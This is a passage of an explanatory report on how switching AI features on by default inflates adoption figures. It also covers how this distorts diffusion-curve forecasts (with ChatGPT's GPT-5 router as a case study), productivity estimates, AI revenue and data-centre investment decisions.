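Frequent use of a feature may also reflect frequent use of the product around it. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) studied an assistant built into Ctrip, China's largest online travel service, and found a strong association between using the assistant and already being an active Ctrip customer. Suppose one customer opens the app on 20 days a month and uses the assistant on four of them, while another opens it on two days and uses the assistant both times. A rule requiring four days of assistant use a month would count only the first customer. Dividing the days each customer used the assistant by the days they opened the app gives 20% for the first and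 100% for the second.

Time spent is harder to interpret. A better assistant may answer in one minute what used to take five, so falling time per user can mean the assistant has improved. Time spent is most useful for ruling out explanations. For example, the Gemini users averaged 11 minutes a day, which is too long to be explained by setting timers.

Any threshold will misclassify some people. In the invented app, suppose 180 of the 600 AI users used the feature at least twice a week, and 110 of them were among the 210 who kept it. The threshold would then include 70 regular users who would not have kept the feature and miss 100 people who wanted it but needed it less often. The total of 180 is close to 210 only because these errors nearly cancel out. A stricter rule, such as Microsoft's requirement of use in nine of the last 12 weeks, which *Adoption Telemetry* describes, would exclude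 more of the 70 but also miss more people who wanted the feature.

### Correcting too much

A forecaster can easily correct for the same people twice. They might keep only the app's 180 regular users, then multiply that by 20% because the holdout rate of 120 is 20% of the published 600. The result is 36, less than a third of the demand in the holdout group. Both corrections remove people who used the feature only because it was on, so the forecaster should apply only one.

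Strict definitions can also exclude real users whose activity is missing from the records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied 564 software developers at one company. According to logs from two AI coding tools, 451 had adopted AI and 113 never had. But 36 of those 113 had submitted work with the company's "created-by-ai" label. Of the 451 adopters, 87 had submitted such work before the month their AI use first appeared in the logs.

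Counting the labelled work as well raised the adoption rate from 80% to 86%. It also raised the study's estimate of AI's effect by about 16%, because some developers in the comparison group had been using AI all along.

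## Forecasting how fast AI and its new capabilities spread

Forecasters project adoption by fitting a diffusion curve to past figures. If a company raised those figures by turning a feature on by default, the fitted curve extrapolates the one-off increase as if it were continuing growth.

### The logistic curve

The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic:

share using the technology at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

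K is the ceiling, and t₀ is the midpoint, when the share reaches half of K and is growing fastest. The growth rate r controls how steep the curve is. The odds, meaning the number of users divided by the number of people who will use the technology but haven't started, are multiplied by e^r every year.

In an invented example, everyone will eventually use an AI feature, so the ceiling, K, is 100%. Deliberate use rises from 10% to 15% in a year, which means the odds grow by a factor of 1.59, from 0.111 (10/90) to 0.176 (15/85). If the odds keep growing at this rate, they reach 1, which is a 50% share, 4.75 years after the start.

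That same year, however, the company switches the feature on for many customers. Another 15% of people use it only because it is on, so the published figure rises from 10% to 30%. The odds now seem to grow by a factor of 3.86 a year, and the fitted curve reaches 50% at year 1.6.

The table continues the example on the assumption that deliberate use keeps following its own curve and that about 18% of everyone else keeps using the feature because it is on by default.

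| Year | Deliberate use | Published series | Forecast from the first two published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 22% | 36% | 62% |
| 3 | 31% | 43% | 86% |
| 4 | 41% | 52% | 96% |
| 5 | 53% | 61% | 99% |

The published series grows by 20 percentage points in the first year and only 6 in the second, because the rollout is over. Deliberate use grows faster in the second year than in the first, but a forecaster might conclude from the published series that the feature has almost finished spreading. If they estimate the ceiling from the data, the curve through 10%, 30% and 36% levels off just above 36%. The rollout therefore makes a forecast at year 2 far too low, after making one at year 1 far too high.

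A gradual rollout can raise the fitted ceiling instead. For three figures a, b and c at equal intervals, the logistic curve that passes through them has this ceiling:

K = (b²(a + c) − 2abc) / (b² − ac)

The formula works only if b² is larger than ac, since otherwise the series shows no sign of levelling off. If deliberate use rises from 10% to 15% to 20%, the formula gives a ceiling of 30%. If the company extends the default in stages, adding 5 points to the second figure and 15 to the third, the series becomes 10%, 20%, 35%. The formula then gives a ceiling of 80%, and the series has no sudden jump from which a forecaster could spot the error.

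A simple safeguard is to leave out any interval in which the default changed. In the table, a curve with a 100% ceiling fitted only to years 1 and 2 of the published series reaches 50% at about year 4.3. The series itself reaches 50% at about year 3.8, so the error is about half a year instead of more than two years. The curve still forecasts the published total, so forecasting deliberate use also requires the corrections described earlier.

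Some defaults distort adoption figures much less, because most people had already chosen the option. In September 2026 OpenAI changed a default in ChatGPT's health feature so that the chatbot could use newly connected health data without asking each time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen that setting. If new users are similar, the default can add at most 30 percentage points to the share of users who have it.

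### The Bass model

The marketing scientist Frank Bass published another widely used model in 1969. It separates people who start using a product on their own from people who follow others. In a simplified yearly form:

new users in a year = (p + q × A/m) × (m − A)

A is the share of people using the product at the start of the year, and m is the ceiling, so m − A is the share who have yet to start. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance that one of them starts during the year without influence from existing users, for example because of an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that chance rises as more people use the product. If p is zero, the continuous form of the model becomes a logistic curve.

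In the invented example, suppose the ceiling is 100% and p is 0.01. The rise in deliberate use from 10% to 15% gives a q of about 0.46, but the published rise to 30% gives about 2.12, because the model counts the effect of the company's decision as word of mouth. With the higher q, the model forecasts 75% for year 2, which is even further off than the logistic curve's 62%.

A default-on rollout is more like a very high p (the rate of adoption independent of other users) that lasts for a single year, since the company reaches its customers whether or not their friends use the feature. Mistaking it for a high q (the effect of existing users on adoption) could be expensive for a rival without a default of its own. If the rival relied on a q of 2.12, it might give its app to a few early users and expect them to bring in everyone else.

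Neither curve ever falls, because both treat adoption as permanent. But the number of monthly or weekly active users can fall, because people lose interest or the company switches the feature off.

### Testing the claim that AI spread faster than anything before it

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report aimed at governments, calls ChatGPT "the fastest-adopted technology in history" based on its growth from 1 million users in 2022 to more than 800 million weekly users. An earlier form of the claim compared ChatGPT with other apps. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* recalls February 2023 headlines about ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix.

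Raw user totals favour recent products, partly because the world's population has grown. It was about 1.6 billion in 1900, so 800 million users would have been half of all people then, compared with about a tenth today. A new online service can also draw on another product's users. In July 2023 Meta's app Threads passed 100 million sign-ups in five days, partly because people could join with their Instagram accounts.

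Comparing technologies by the share of a population that uses them is a fairer test. Bick, Blandin and Deming compared their surveys of American adults with older data on computers and the internet, counting years from each technology's first mass-market product.

| Technology | What was counted | Source of the data | Early reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Adults aged 18 to 64 who said they used it | Real-Time Population Survey | Nearly 40% in August 2024, under two years after ChatGPT's launch |
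| Personal computers | People who said they used one | Current Population Survey, from 1984 | 20% three years after IBM's PC |
| Internet | People who used it | Current Population Survey from 2001, and estimates from the International Telecommunication Union | 20% after two years |

The Harvard Gazette (2024) gives the early adoption figures. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* lists the surveys and says the internet took about five years, and PCs about 12, to reach AI's level of use. AI's lead in overall use is therefore large, and it would be larger if the researchers had counted PC adoption from 1977, when the Apple II went on sale.

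At work, where employers bought the computers, PCs spread almost as fast as generative AI has. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 28% of workers used generative AI on the job after two years, compared with 25% who used PCs after three. Most of the difference in overall use therefore comes from use at home, where a family in the early 1980s had to buy its own computer, usually for hundreds of dollars or more.

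Generative AI and the PC spread at work at similar enough rates that a revised estimate can change the conclusion about which spread faster. An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put the share of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week at 23%, and concluded that it had spread as fast as the PC. The published version puts the share at 27% for the same period, late 2024, and concludes that AI has spread faster. In July 2026, the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* still described the two as equally fast.

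Comparisons with smartphones have a similar problem. Epoch AI found that about 34% of American voters aged 65 and over had used AI in the past week in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch. Smartphone ownership in that age group was 30% to 40% around 2015 and 2016, eight or nine years after the first iPhone. But Epoch AI is comparing people who used a mostly free service at least once in a week with people who had bought a device that could cost hundreds of dollars. The age group is also made up of different people. Someone who was 70 in 2025 was 40 in 1995 and may have used computers for half their life.

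A forecaster can adjust for hardware by measuring each technology's adoption only among people who already had the necessary device. If, for example, only 40% of Americans had a computer when 20% were online, half of those with the hardware would have been using the internet after two years. AI reached 40% of a population in which nearly everyone had a phone or a computer, so by this measure the internet would have spread faster.

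Users also differ in how much they use a technology, but adoption figures count a person who asked a chatbot one question the same as a bookkeeper who used a spreadsheet every working day of 1984. NBER reports that 32.7% of adults used generative AI outside work in August 2024, but only 6.4% had used it every day in the previous week. The published version of Bick, Blandin and Deming's paper estimates that AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all work hours.

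ChatGPT may well have reached more people in less time than any earlier technology that had to be sold or installed. Defaults probably explain little of that early speed, because people had to seek out ChatGPT, the most common product in the August 2024 survey at 28%. Cheap access on devices people already owned explains more. Growth since then is harder to compare, because companies have put AI into many more products.

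### What forecasts of AI's spread rest on

In December 2025 Epoch AI expected the number of users to grow more slowly in the United States than in the world as a whole, because so many people in rich countries already used ChatGPT. It added that growth could continue or even speed up if companies built AI into popular products.

Microsoft's telemetry has not shown the expected difference so far. Between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, its figure for American use rose by 17% and its world figure rose by 15%, from 16.3% to 18.8%. AI in search and messaging can't explain much of the American rise, because Microsoft's list of services mostly leaves it out.

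The apparent slowdown in Microsoft's worldwide AI adoption figures may only reflect reporting periods of different lengths. Microsoft reported a rise of 1.5 percentage points, from 16.3% to 17.8%, for the first quarter of 2026, and a rise of 1.0 point for the second. If the 16.3% covers the whole second half of 2025, as the American figure does, the first rise took four and a half months, measured between the midpoints of the periods, and the second took three. Adoption then grew by a third of a point a month in both cases. At that constant rate, it would reach 20% around September 2026.

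A survey gives a higher starting point. In Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, use among adults aged 18 to 64 rose by 10 points in a year to 54.6%. A logistic curve through those two figures can be extended with different ceilings:

| Assumed ceiling | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 90% |
| 80% | 63% | 78% |

The assumed ceiling barely changes the forecast for 2026 but changes the forecast for 2030 by 12 points. If a rollout leads a forecaster to assume too high a ceiling, the resulting error will appear mostly in long-range forecasts, which take years to check.

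Forecasts of AI use by firms often rely on managers' expectations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that firms expect their use of AI other than generative AI to rise over the next three years. They expect the largest increases in data processing with machine learning and in robotics and autonomous vehicles. Managers can't report features that suppliers have yet to switch on, so these forecasts may be too low for AI built into the software firms buy. They may also be too high for planned projects that firms later abandon.

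Surveys disagree on whether the use of generative AI at work is rising or falling. The Stanford page notes that Hartley and colleagues found a fall in the share of workers using it, while both Gallup and Bick, Blandin and Deming found continued growth towards 50%. A curve fitted to one survey will follow that survey's trend, so it is worth fitting the same curve to a second survey before trusting either forecast.

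### From using AI to using what it can now do

AI and its newest abilities spread separately. Capability lag is the time between an AI system becoming able to do something and ordinary people using it for that. AI Overviews have to appear within moments on a huge number of searches, which favours small, fast models. Someone who reads an Overview about a museum's opening hours is an AI user by many counts, but hasn't used a model that can build a working program or spend an hour on a research question.

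OpenAI uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what its tools can do and how typical people use them. It measures the gap with reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber.

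People don't always use the AI features they have access to. Of monthly active users at companies that paid for ChatGPT Enterprise, 14% had never used reasoning, 19% had never used data analysis and 12% had never used search. A count of paid accounts would have included all of these users.

heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI equates using more reasoning with being more productive, and that greater use mainly benefits OpenAI. Reasoning tokens also depend on settings the company controls. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time for one of its models because users preferred faster answers, and it made another small cut in February. The average subscriber's reasoning tokens could have fallen after each change even if everyone kept asking the same questions.

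Some people may rarely use AI reasoning because they don't need it. Epoch AI questions how much progress in coding or advanced science matters to people who mostly use AI to look things up. If someone wants to know which year a bridge opened, a fast model may serve them as well as a slow one. A forecaster who treats the whole gap in reasoning use as future growth assumes that people have harder questions they would ask if they knew they could.

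### OpenAI's automatic routing

OpenAI ran a large test of whether a default can bring stronger abilities to ordinary users. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which takes longer but handles hard questions better, had to pick it from a confusing list. GPT-5, released that month, came with a router, a program that sends each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. Fortune (2025) reports that the system included smaller "mini" versions of both, so a question sent to a reasoning model did not necessarily reach the best one.

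On August 10, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the share of users using reasoning models each day had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), who quotes the figures, notes how few people had used the old list to choose a better model.

The figures are Altman's own, and in the quoted passage he doesn't attribute the rise to the router. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* does. The router is the most likely explanation, particularly for free users, who had hardly used reasoning before. But the launch also drew heavy publicity, and some people must have tried the new reasoning model out of curiosity. OpenAI gave no comparison with users who had GPT-5 without the router.

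On a given day, the router gave reasoning to only 7% of free users. These users may not have known they were using it, so most of the increase came from the default.

OpenAI then gradually withdrew the default:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Soon after the launch, users can choose "Auto", "Fast" or "Thinking" themselves |
| December 11, 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for the free plan and for Go, a cheap subscription |
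| March 17, 2026 | For paying users, automatic switching becomes an option in a "Configure" menu |
| September 14, 2026 | Automatic switching ends for Plus and Pro, except for safety purposes |

The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* quotes Altman's prediction that "most users will want Auto". Four months later, OpenAI removed Auto for most users, saying that it wanted "to maximize choice" and that free and Go users preferred the standard chat.

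There are two other explanations for the December change. The Decoder, drawing on a report in WIRED, cites an unnamed source who said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI was saving money and counting on many people not to check which model they had. One anonymous source is weak evidence, though OpenAI's later cuts to thinking time also suggest users disliked waiting. Both explanations could easily be true.

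If the source is right, the router led more people to use reasoning but reduced the number who opened the app each day. Someone forecasting from daily active users would have counted removing the router as progress because that number would have risen, even though the use of reasoning would have fallen.

The episode also shows that a diffusion curve can fail badly on a series that a company controls. The share of free users on reasoning models rose from about 1% to 7% in three days. A logistic curve fitted to that rise, with a 100% ceiling, would have put half of free users on reasoning models within about a week of the launch. The company ended automatic switching in December, a decision that could not have been forecast from any S-curve.

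The release notes for the December and September cuts don't report how many people kept choosing reasoning by hand. If the share of free users doing so fell back below 1%, four months of routing taught them almost nothing about when reasoning helps. If it settled at, say, 3%, the default probably created some lasting demand, although general growth in interest could explain part of the rise.

In December 2026, ChatGPT users on the free and Go plans have to select "Think" if they want reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, that option uses Luna, the same small model that handles their ordinary chats. So even a free user who has learned exactly when to ask for more thinking doesn't get OpenAI's strongest model. The barrier is price, and more exposure to the feature wouldn't remove it. Business customers still have a setting that adds thinking automatically.

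### Whether defaults shorten the lag

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that AI spreads slowly, a case he developed with Sayash Kapoor, also of Princeton University. They divide the path of a new technology into four stages: researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, early users adopt those products, and finally people and organisations adapt to them. Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products", since a model's test scores don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

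The last stage is usually the slowest. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which did little for factories that merely swapped a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned buildings and jobs around electricity. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, quotes their conclusion that AI's transformative effects on the economy and society will also take decades.

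On this view, adoption figures can rise very quickly even while diffusion is slow. By late 2024, 45% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, but it assisted at most 7% of work hours. In the Census Bureau's survey a year later, two-thirds of firms using AI used it only to help employees with tasks they already did.

The opposing view is that much of the lag comes from people not knowing what AI can do, and that turning a feature on by default can help them find out. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and left users to choose whether to use it. Eleven months later, only 7% of Plus subscribers used reasoning on a given day. Within days of the router's introduction, 24% did. An advertising campaign or training course probably would not have worked so fast.

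People can also learn by using a product, as some did in the Bing experiment. OpenAI reports that six months after joining ChatGPT, people had doubled the number of kinds of task they had tried.

OpenAI counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so the count can't fall. Someone who does four kinds of task each month, but not always the same four, will raise the count without becoming more skilled or adventurous. OpenAI also leaves out people who sent no messages in the 28 days after creating an account. Everyone in the data had chosen to join ChatGPT, whereas default-on features mostly add people who hadn't looked for AI.

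A default can teach people about an ability only if they notice the ability and connect it with the better result. The router didn't reliably lead users to do either. A user saw that an answer took longer, but may not have known that a different model had written it. The Decoder notes that most users don't know ChatGPT has models with different abilities. Defaults in other products could mislead people, because someone who knows AI only from quick summaries may conclude that it can only summarise.

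Better design could remove some of these obstacles. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering in ChatGPT while it continues to think, so people no longer have to wait for it to finish thinking. If waiting was the main reason users disliked the router, a new version might keep more of them, though it would still cost OpenAI more to run than a fast model.

Software developers have adapted quickly to AI. Microsoft reports that Git pushes (uploads of code changes) rose 78% worldwide in a year, and it credits better AI coding tools. Programmers can try a new tool without rebuilding a factory, and many can test its work immediately. But AI agents also upload code, so the figure doesn't mean that 78% more programmers used AI or that they produced 78% more useful software.

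Turning AI features on by default can greatly shorten the third of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages, in which people first use a product. The evidence that it shortens the fourth stage is much weaker, because nobody has shown that people who discovered a capability this way went on to reorganise their work around it.

A forecaster should first choose which AI ability to forecast, then find a data series that records its use. The share of adults who see an AI summary each month may already be close to its ceiling, while the share who hand a day's work to an AI agent may be near the start of its adoption curve. For any ability that people get automatically, the forecast needs at least two scenarios, one in which the company keeps paying for the default and one in which it withdraws it.

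## Forecasting productivity, revenue and investment

Economists turn an adoption figure into a productivity forecast by multiplying it by two measures of how much AI helps the people who use it:

gain in output = share of workers using AI × share of their hours in which they use it × saving in those hours

Suppose 30% of workers use AI for 10% of their hours and save 20% of the time in those hours. The productivity gain is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.6%. A software supplier then switches on an assistant for everyone, and the share of workers using AI rises to 60%. A forecaster who updates only that share doubles the estimated gain to 1.2%. But if the additional 30% use AI for 1% of their hours and save 5% of the time in those hours, they add just 0.015 percentage points, and the true gain is 0.615%.

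New data on the other two terms won't fix this if the forecaster averages each term separately. Across all users, AI now assists an average of 5.5% of hours, and the simple average of the two savings rates is 12.5%. Multiplying 60% by those averages gives 0.41%, which is too low because people who save 20% work most of the AI-assisted hours. It is safer to ask each worker how much time they saved and add up the answers.

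### Hours and savings in American data

The Real-Time Population Survey measures workers' use of generative AI every quarter. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the survey's figures for the second quarter of 2026: 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours, and it saved workers 2.2% of their hours.

The 6.3% covers everyone's hours, so it already combines the first two terms of the formula. Multiplying it by 39.2% would count adoption twice. Separating the terms gives approximately:

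39.2% × 16.1% × 34.4% ≈ 2.2%

In other words, AI assisted about 16% of users' hours, and for every hour they spent with it they saved roughly 20 minutes.

Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate that AI saved 1.41% of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026. But the share of workers using AI in a given week grew almost as fast, from about 26% in November 2024, by Allen's figures, to 39.2%. Time saved per user therefore hardly changed, going from about 5.4% of working hours to 5.5%, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week.

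So far, assuming that new users save as much as existing ones would have given about the right total for the American workforce. The invented example may understate the savings of people who knowingly start using AI at work. Or newcomers may save less while experienced users save more, leaving the average unchanged. Bick and colleagues found that workers with at least six months' experience use AI for more of their tasks. A survey that followed the same people over time could show how much each explanation matters.

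AI use has plenty of room to deepen. In the same research, more than 80% of occupations had at least one in five workers using AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks had more than half of the people who do them using AI for that task.

Time saved doesn't translate one for one into output. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) applied a standard model of the economy to the late-2024 answers and estimated that saving 1.4% of hours raised productivity by 1.1%. If that ratio still holds, the latest time saving implies a productivity gain of about 1.7%.

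That gain has built up since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so it amounts to around half a percentage point a year. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fed study* that American productivity rose 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024. Someone who read the gain as one year's growth would conclude that AI explained more than all of the 2023 rise, or most of the 2024 rise.

### How far to trust the time savings

The survey asks people how many more hours they would have needed last week "to complete the same amount of work" without AI. Someone who used AI to write a long report that nobody needed could truthfully say it saved four hours, even though their employer gained nothing.

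Time savings also vary widely between users. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that AI cut working time by an average of 3.8% among people who had used it in the previous week, and by 1.4% across the whole workforce. About half of the users saved almost nothing, a minority saved more than 20%, and a few took longer than they would have without AI. If a forecast assumes that non-users given a default-on assistant will save as much as the average user, it assumes that a similar share of them will save more than 20%.

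Some published figures for time saved don't fit the formula. CBS News reports on a Census Bureau survey in which 15% of employees who used AI at work said it saved them three hours per task, and another 15% said four hours. Without knowing how many of these tasks people do in a week, a forecaster can't convert those answers into a share of working hours.

Workers may also take the time they save as leisure on the job. The St. Louis Fed points out that they can do this if employers don't know a task has become quicker, which makes workers better off without raising output. In Denmark, though, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that 85% of chatbot users put saved time into other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. People may be reluctant to admit to taking more breaks, even in an anonymous survey.

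#### The Danish records

Denmark's employment records measure pay and hours without relying on workers' memories. In the first version of their study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported average time savings of 3% and ruled out effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 1%. The 2026 version follows workers to December 2024 and rules out average effects larger than 2%. It links the records to survey answers from 25,000 people in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as software development and customer support. Even people who used chatbots daily had no detectable change in pay or hours.

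Chatbots may still have raised productivity, because a clerk who handles more cases in the same hours for the same wage produces more without changing the record of either hours or wages. The researchers had no company financial data after 2022, so they couldn't measure output. The records also stop two years after ChatGPT's launch, and AI systems have become far more capable since then.

The survey answers are more useful for judging what happens when employers supply AI. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers provided a chatbot but didn't encourage its use, 57% had used one, but users reported smaller gains. Where employers encouraged use but didn't provide a chatbot, 76% had used one, 18% used one daily, and users reported larger gains.

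A company chatbot that nobody promotes is fairly similar to an assistant that arrives in a software update. One explanation for the smaller gains is that easier access draws in people who benefit less. Humlum and Vestergaard's theoretical model predicts this when workers adopt according to their own benefit. But they don't separate this from the effect of the chatbot itself, and they suggest that some employers supplied tools mainly to prevent misuse.

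### How leading estimates treat adoption

The best-known low estimate doesn't use a count of AI users. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu started from the tasks that make up the economy. AI could do about 20% of them, he assumed that using it would be worthwhile for 23% of those, and he put the saving in labour costs at about 27%. Labour made up 57% of the cost of the tasks:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

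This is the ten-year gain in total factor productivity, which measures output relative to all the labour and capital used. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that Acemoglu lowered the estimate to about 0.55% to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. A later update adds that in October 2026 he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected but maintained that businesses were still slow to adopt AI in production.

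*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) adds an explicit adoption term to Acemoglu's formula. Arnon, writing for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, bases the pace of adoption on that of earlier technologies such as the PC and the internet, and forecasts a productivity gain of 1.5% by 2035.

Arnon's adoption rate is the share of profitable AI uses that businesses have taken up, so the share of workers who use AI is not a substitute for it. He cites a survey in which 26.4% of workers used generative AI at work in late 2024. Putting 26.4% into the formula, with Acemoglu's figure for labour's share of costs, would imply that AI had already raised productivity by about 0.35%. Arnon himself forecast that AI would add only 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025.

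Arnon also estimates that 40% of the economy is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's share, even though both use the same ratings of what AI can do. The estimates differ mainly because Arnon includes tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of, which Acemoglu leaves out. This choice affects the forecast as much as doubling the adoption rate would.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a similar formula and gets about 20% over ten years, nearly 30 times Acemoglu's result. It projects that better models will raise productivity on exposed tasks by 175.1%, but it also drops the assumption that only 23% of those tasks are worth automating. Restoring that assumption would cut the result to 4.6%. The formula also requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%, not a productivity gain. A 175.1% rise in productivity shortens a task by about 64%, and using 64% as well would cut the result to 1.7%.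 The true effect could be larger if businesses did much more of the work that AI made cheaper.

Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise American labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years once adoption was widespread. A forecaster who counted exposure to default-on features as widespread adoption would start those ten years too early.

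Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI + Generative AI in the Labor Market*, object that existing answers about AI's economic effects take the form "if genAI has these capabilities, then" certain effects follow. Their later data show that use can differ widely from what AI's capabilities would predict. Ratings of what AI can do implied that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but 16.8% did. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% used it, about twice the predicted share.

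The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* multiplies an observed rise of 1.6 percentage points in the share of work hours involving AI by the average productivity gains of 15% to 30% found in studies of real workplaces. The result is an estimated 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth over a year. The magazine considers this estimate almost certainly too high, because it assumes that people put all the saved time to good use.

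Budget forecasts can use other people's estimates instead of adoption data. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a Yale scenario that assumes productivity growth of 2.5% a year, a figure taken from a survey of economists, technologists and others. Growth over the past decade was 1.8% a year. According to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*, the Congressional Budget Office expects AI investment and use to add 0.1 percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth.

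| Estimate | Where adoption comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Assumed to be widespread when the ten years begin | Just under 1.5 points a year |
| Acemoglu (2024) | Assumed: firms use AI for 23% of exposed tasks | 0.55% to 0.7% over ten years |
| St. Louis Fed (2025) | Observed in a survey of workers | 1.1% by late 2024 |
| Arnon (2025) | Assumed to follow earlier technologies | 1.5% by 2035 |
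| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) | Assumed: AI helps with every exposed task | About 20% over ten years |
| The Economist (2026) | Observed in a survey of workers | 0.25 to 0.5 points in a year |
| Yale scenario (2026) | No separate term; relies on forecasters' judgement | 0.7 points a year above the past decade |

The results aren't fully comparable, since some measure output per hour and others measure total factor productivity. But the table shows which estimates a forecaster would have to revise if a published adoption figure turned out to be inflated. Acemoglu's estimate wouldn't change. The St. Louis Fed's would change only if the people who wrongly counted themselves as users also reported saving time, and The Economist's would change only if they also reported hours of use.

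### Revenue as a check on user counts

Revenue can rise only if somebody pays, and Epoch AI treats it as a measure of total AI use because it reflects both the number of users and how heavily they use AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue, or what it would earn in a year at its current rate, was $13 billion in August 2025 and growing about 4.3-fold a year. OpenAI had nearly 800 million weekly users, so this was about $16 a year per weekly user.

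Applying a chatbot's subscription rate and price to a default-on feature can produce absurd forecasts. About one ChatGPT user in twenty paid in 2025, most of them $20 a month. If the 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews subscribed at the same rate and price, 125 million people would pay Google $30 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was only about $19 billion in mid-December 2025.

Standalone subscriptions are the clearest evidence that customers will pay for AI, because they get nothing else for their money. Epoch AI estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in at least 70% of OpenAI's revenue in July 2025. That share has probably fallen since then, as businesses have bought more.

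Spending on APIs is good evidence too, and because developers typically pay for each token, it reflects how much they use a model. But the buyer may not be the person who sees the output. Suppose the maker of a shopping app pays for a model to summarise customer reviews and shows the summaries to everyone. This spending shows that the maker thought the summaries were worth buying, but not that shoppers wanted them. If the maker later decides that the summaries don't increase sales, it can end all of that spending in a day.

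When a supplier bundles AI into a product and raises the price, the extra revenue doesn't show what customers would pay for the AI alone. Suppose 1,000 people pay $10 a month for office software. The supplier adds an AI assistant and raises the price to $12, and 950 people stay. The supplier could report $1,900 a month in new AI revenue, the extra $2 from each remaining customer. If only 200 of them would have paid $2 for the assistant on its own, the demand for AI at that price is $400 a month. The supplier could measure this demand by offering all its customers the software with and without the assistant, with equal prominence, which Microsoft didn't do at first in Australia.

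Ad-funded products are even harder to interpret. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, recalls a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, argued that technology companies would push AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. He was clearly wrong that they couldn't grow, since revenue in the first half of 2026 rose 23% at Alphabet and 30% at Meta from a year earlier. But this growth doesn't show whether people want the default-on features, because most of it comes from advertising and AI also helps the companies choose which ads to show.

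Customers may also be paying for gains they haven't yet had. Lichtenberg describes St. Louis Fed research on about 490,000 earnings calls, in which company executives talk to investors. Around 95% of executives' statements linking AI to productivity were about future gains, and that share has held steady since 2023. In October 2026 the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). If those gains don't arrive, some customers will presumably cancel, so a revenue forecast should account for renewals as well as new sales.

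### From usage to data centres

Companies use demand for AI to justify their vast spending on data centres. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* argues that the largest technology firms are responding partly to "tangible demand", because providers report more interest in AI than they can serve. Growing totals of users and tokens seem to support this argument.

Usage totals are a reasonable guide to how much computing power a company needs, since even unread Overviews use it. But whether a data centre will earn back its cost depends partly on who would pay.

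Suppose a data centre has to earn $2.5 billion a year to break even, and a default-on feature with 500 million users takes up all its capacity. An investor who expects $5 a year from each user will think the data centre breaks even. If only 100 million of them value the feature, and they would pay $15 a year each, the data centre earns $1.5 billion and loses $1 billion a year, even though it runs at full capacity.

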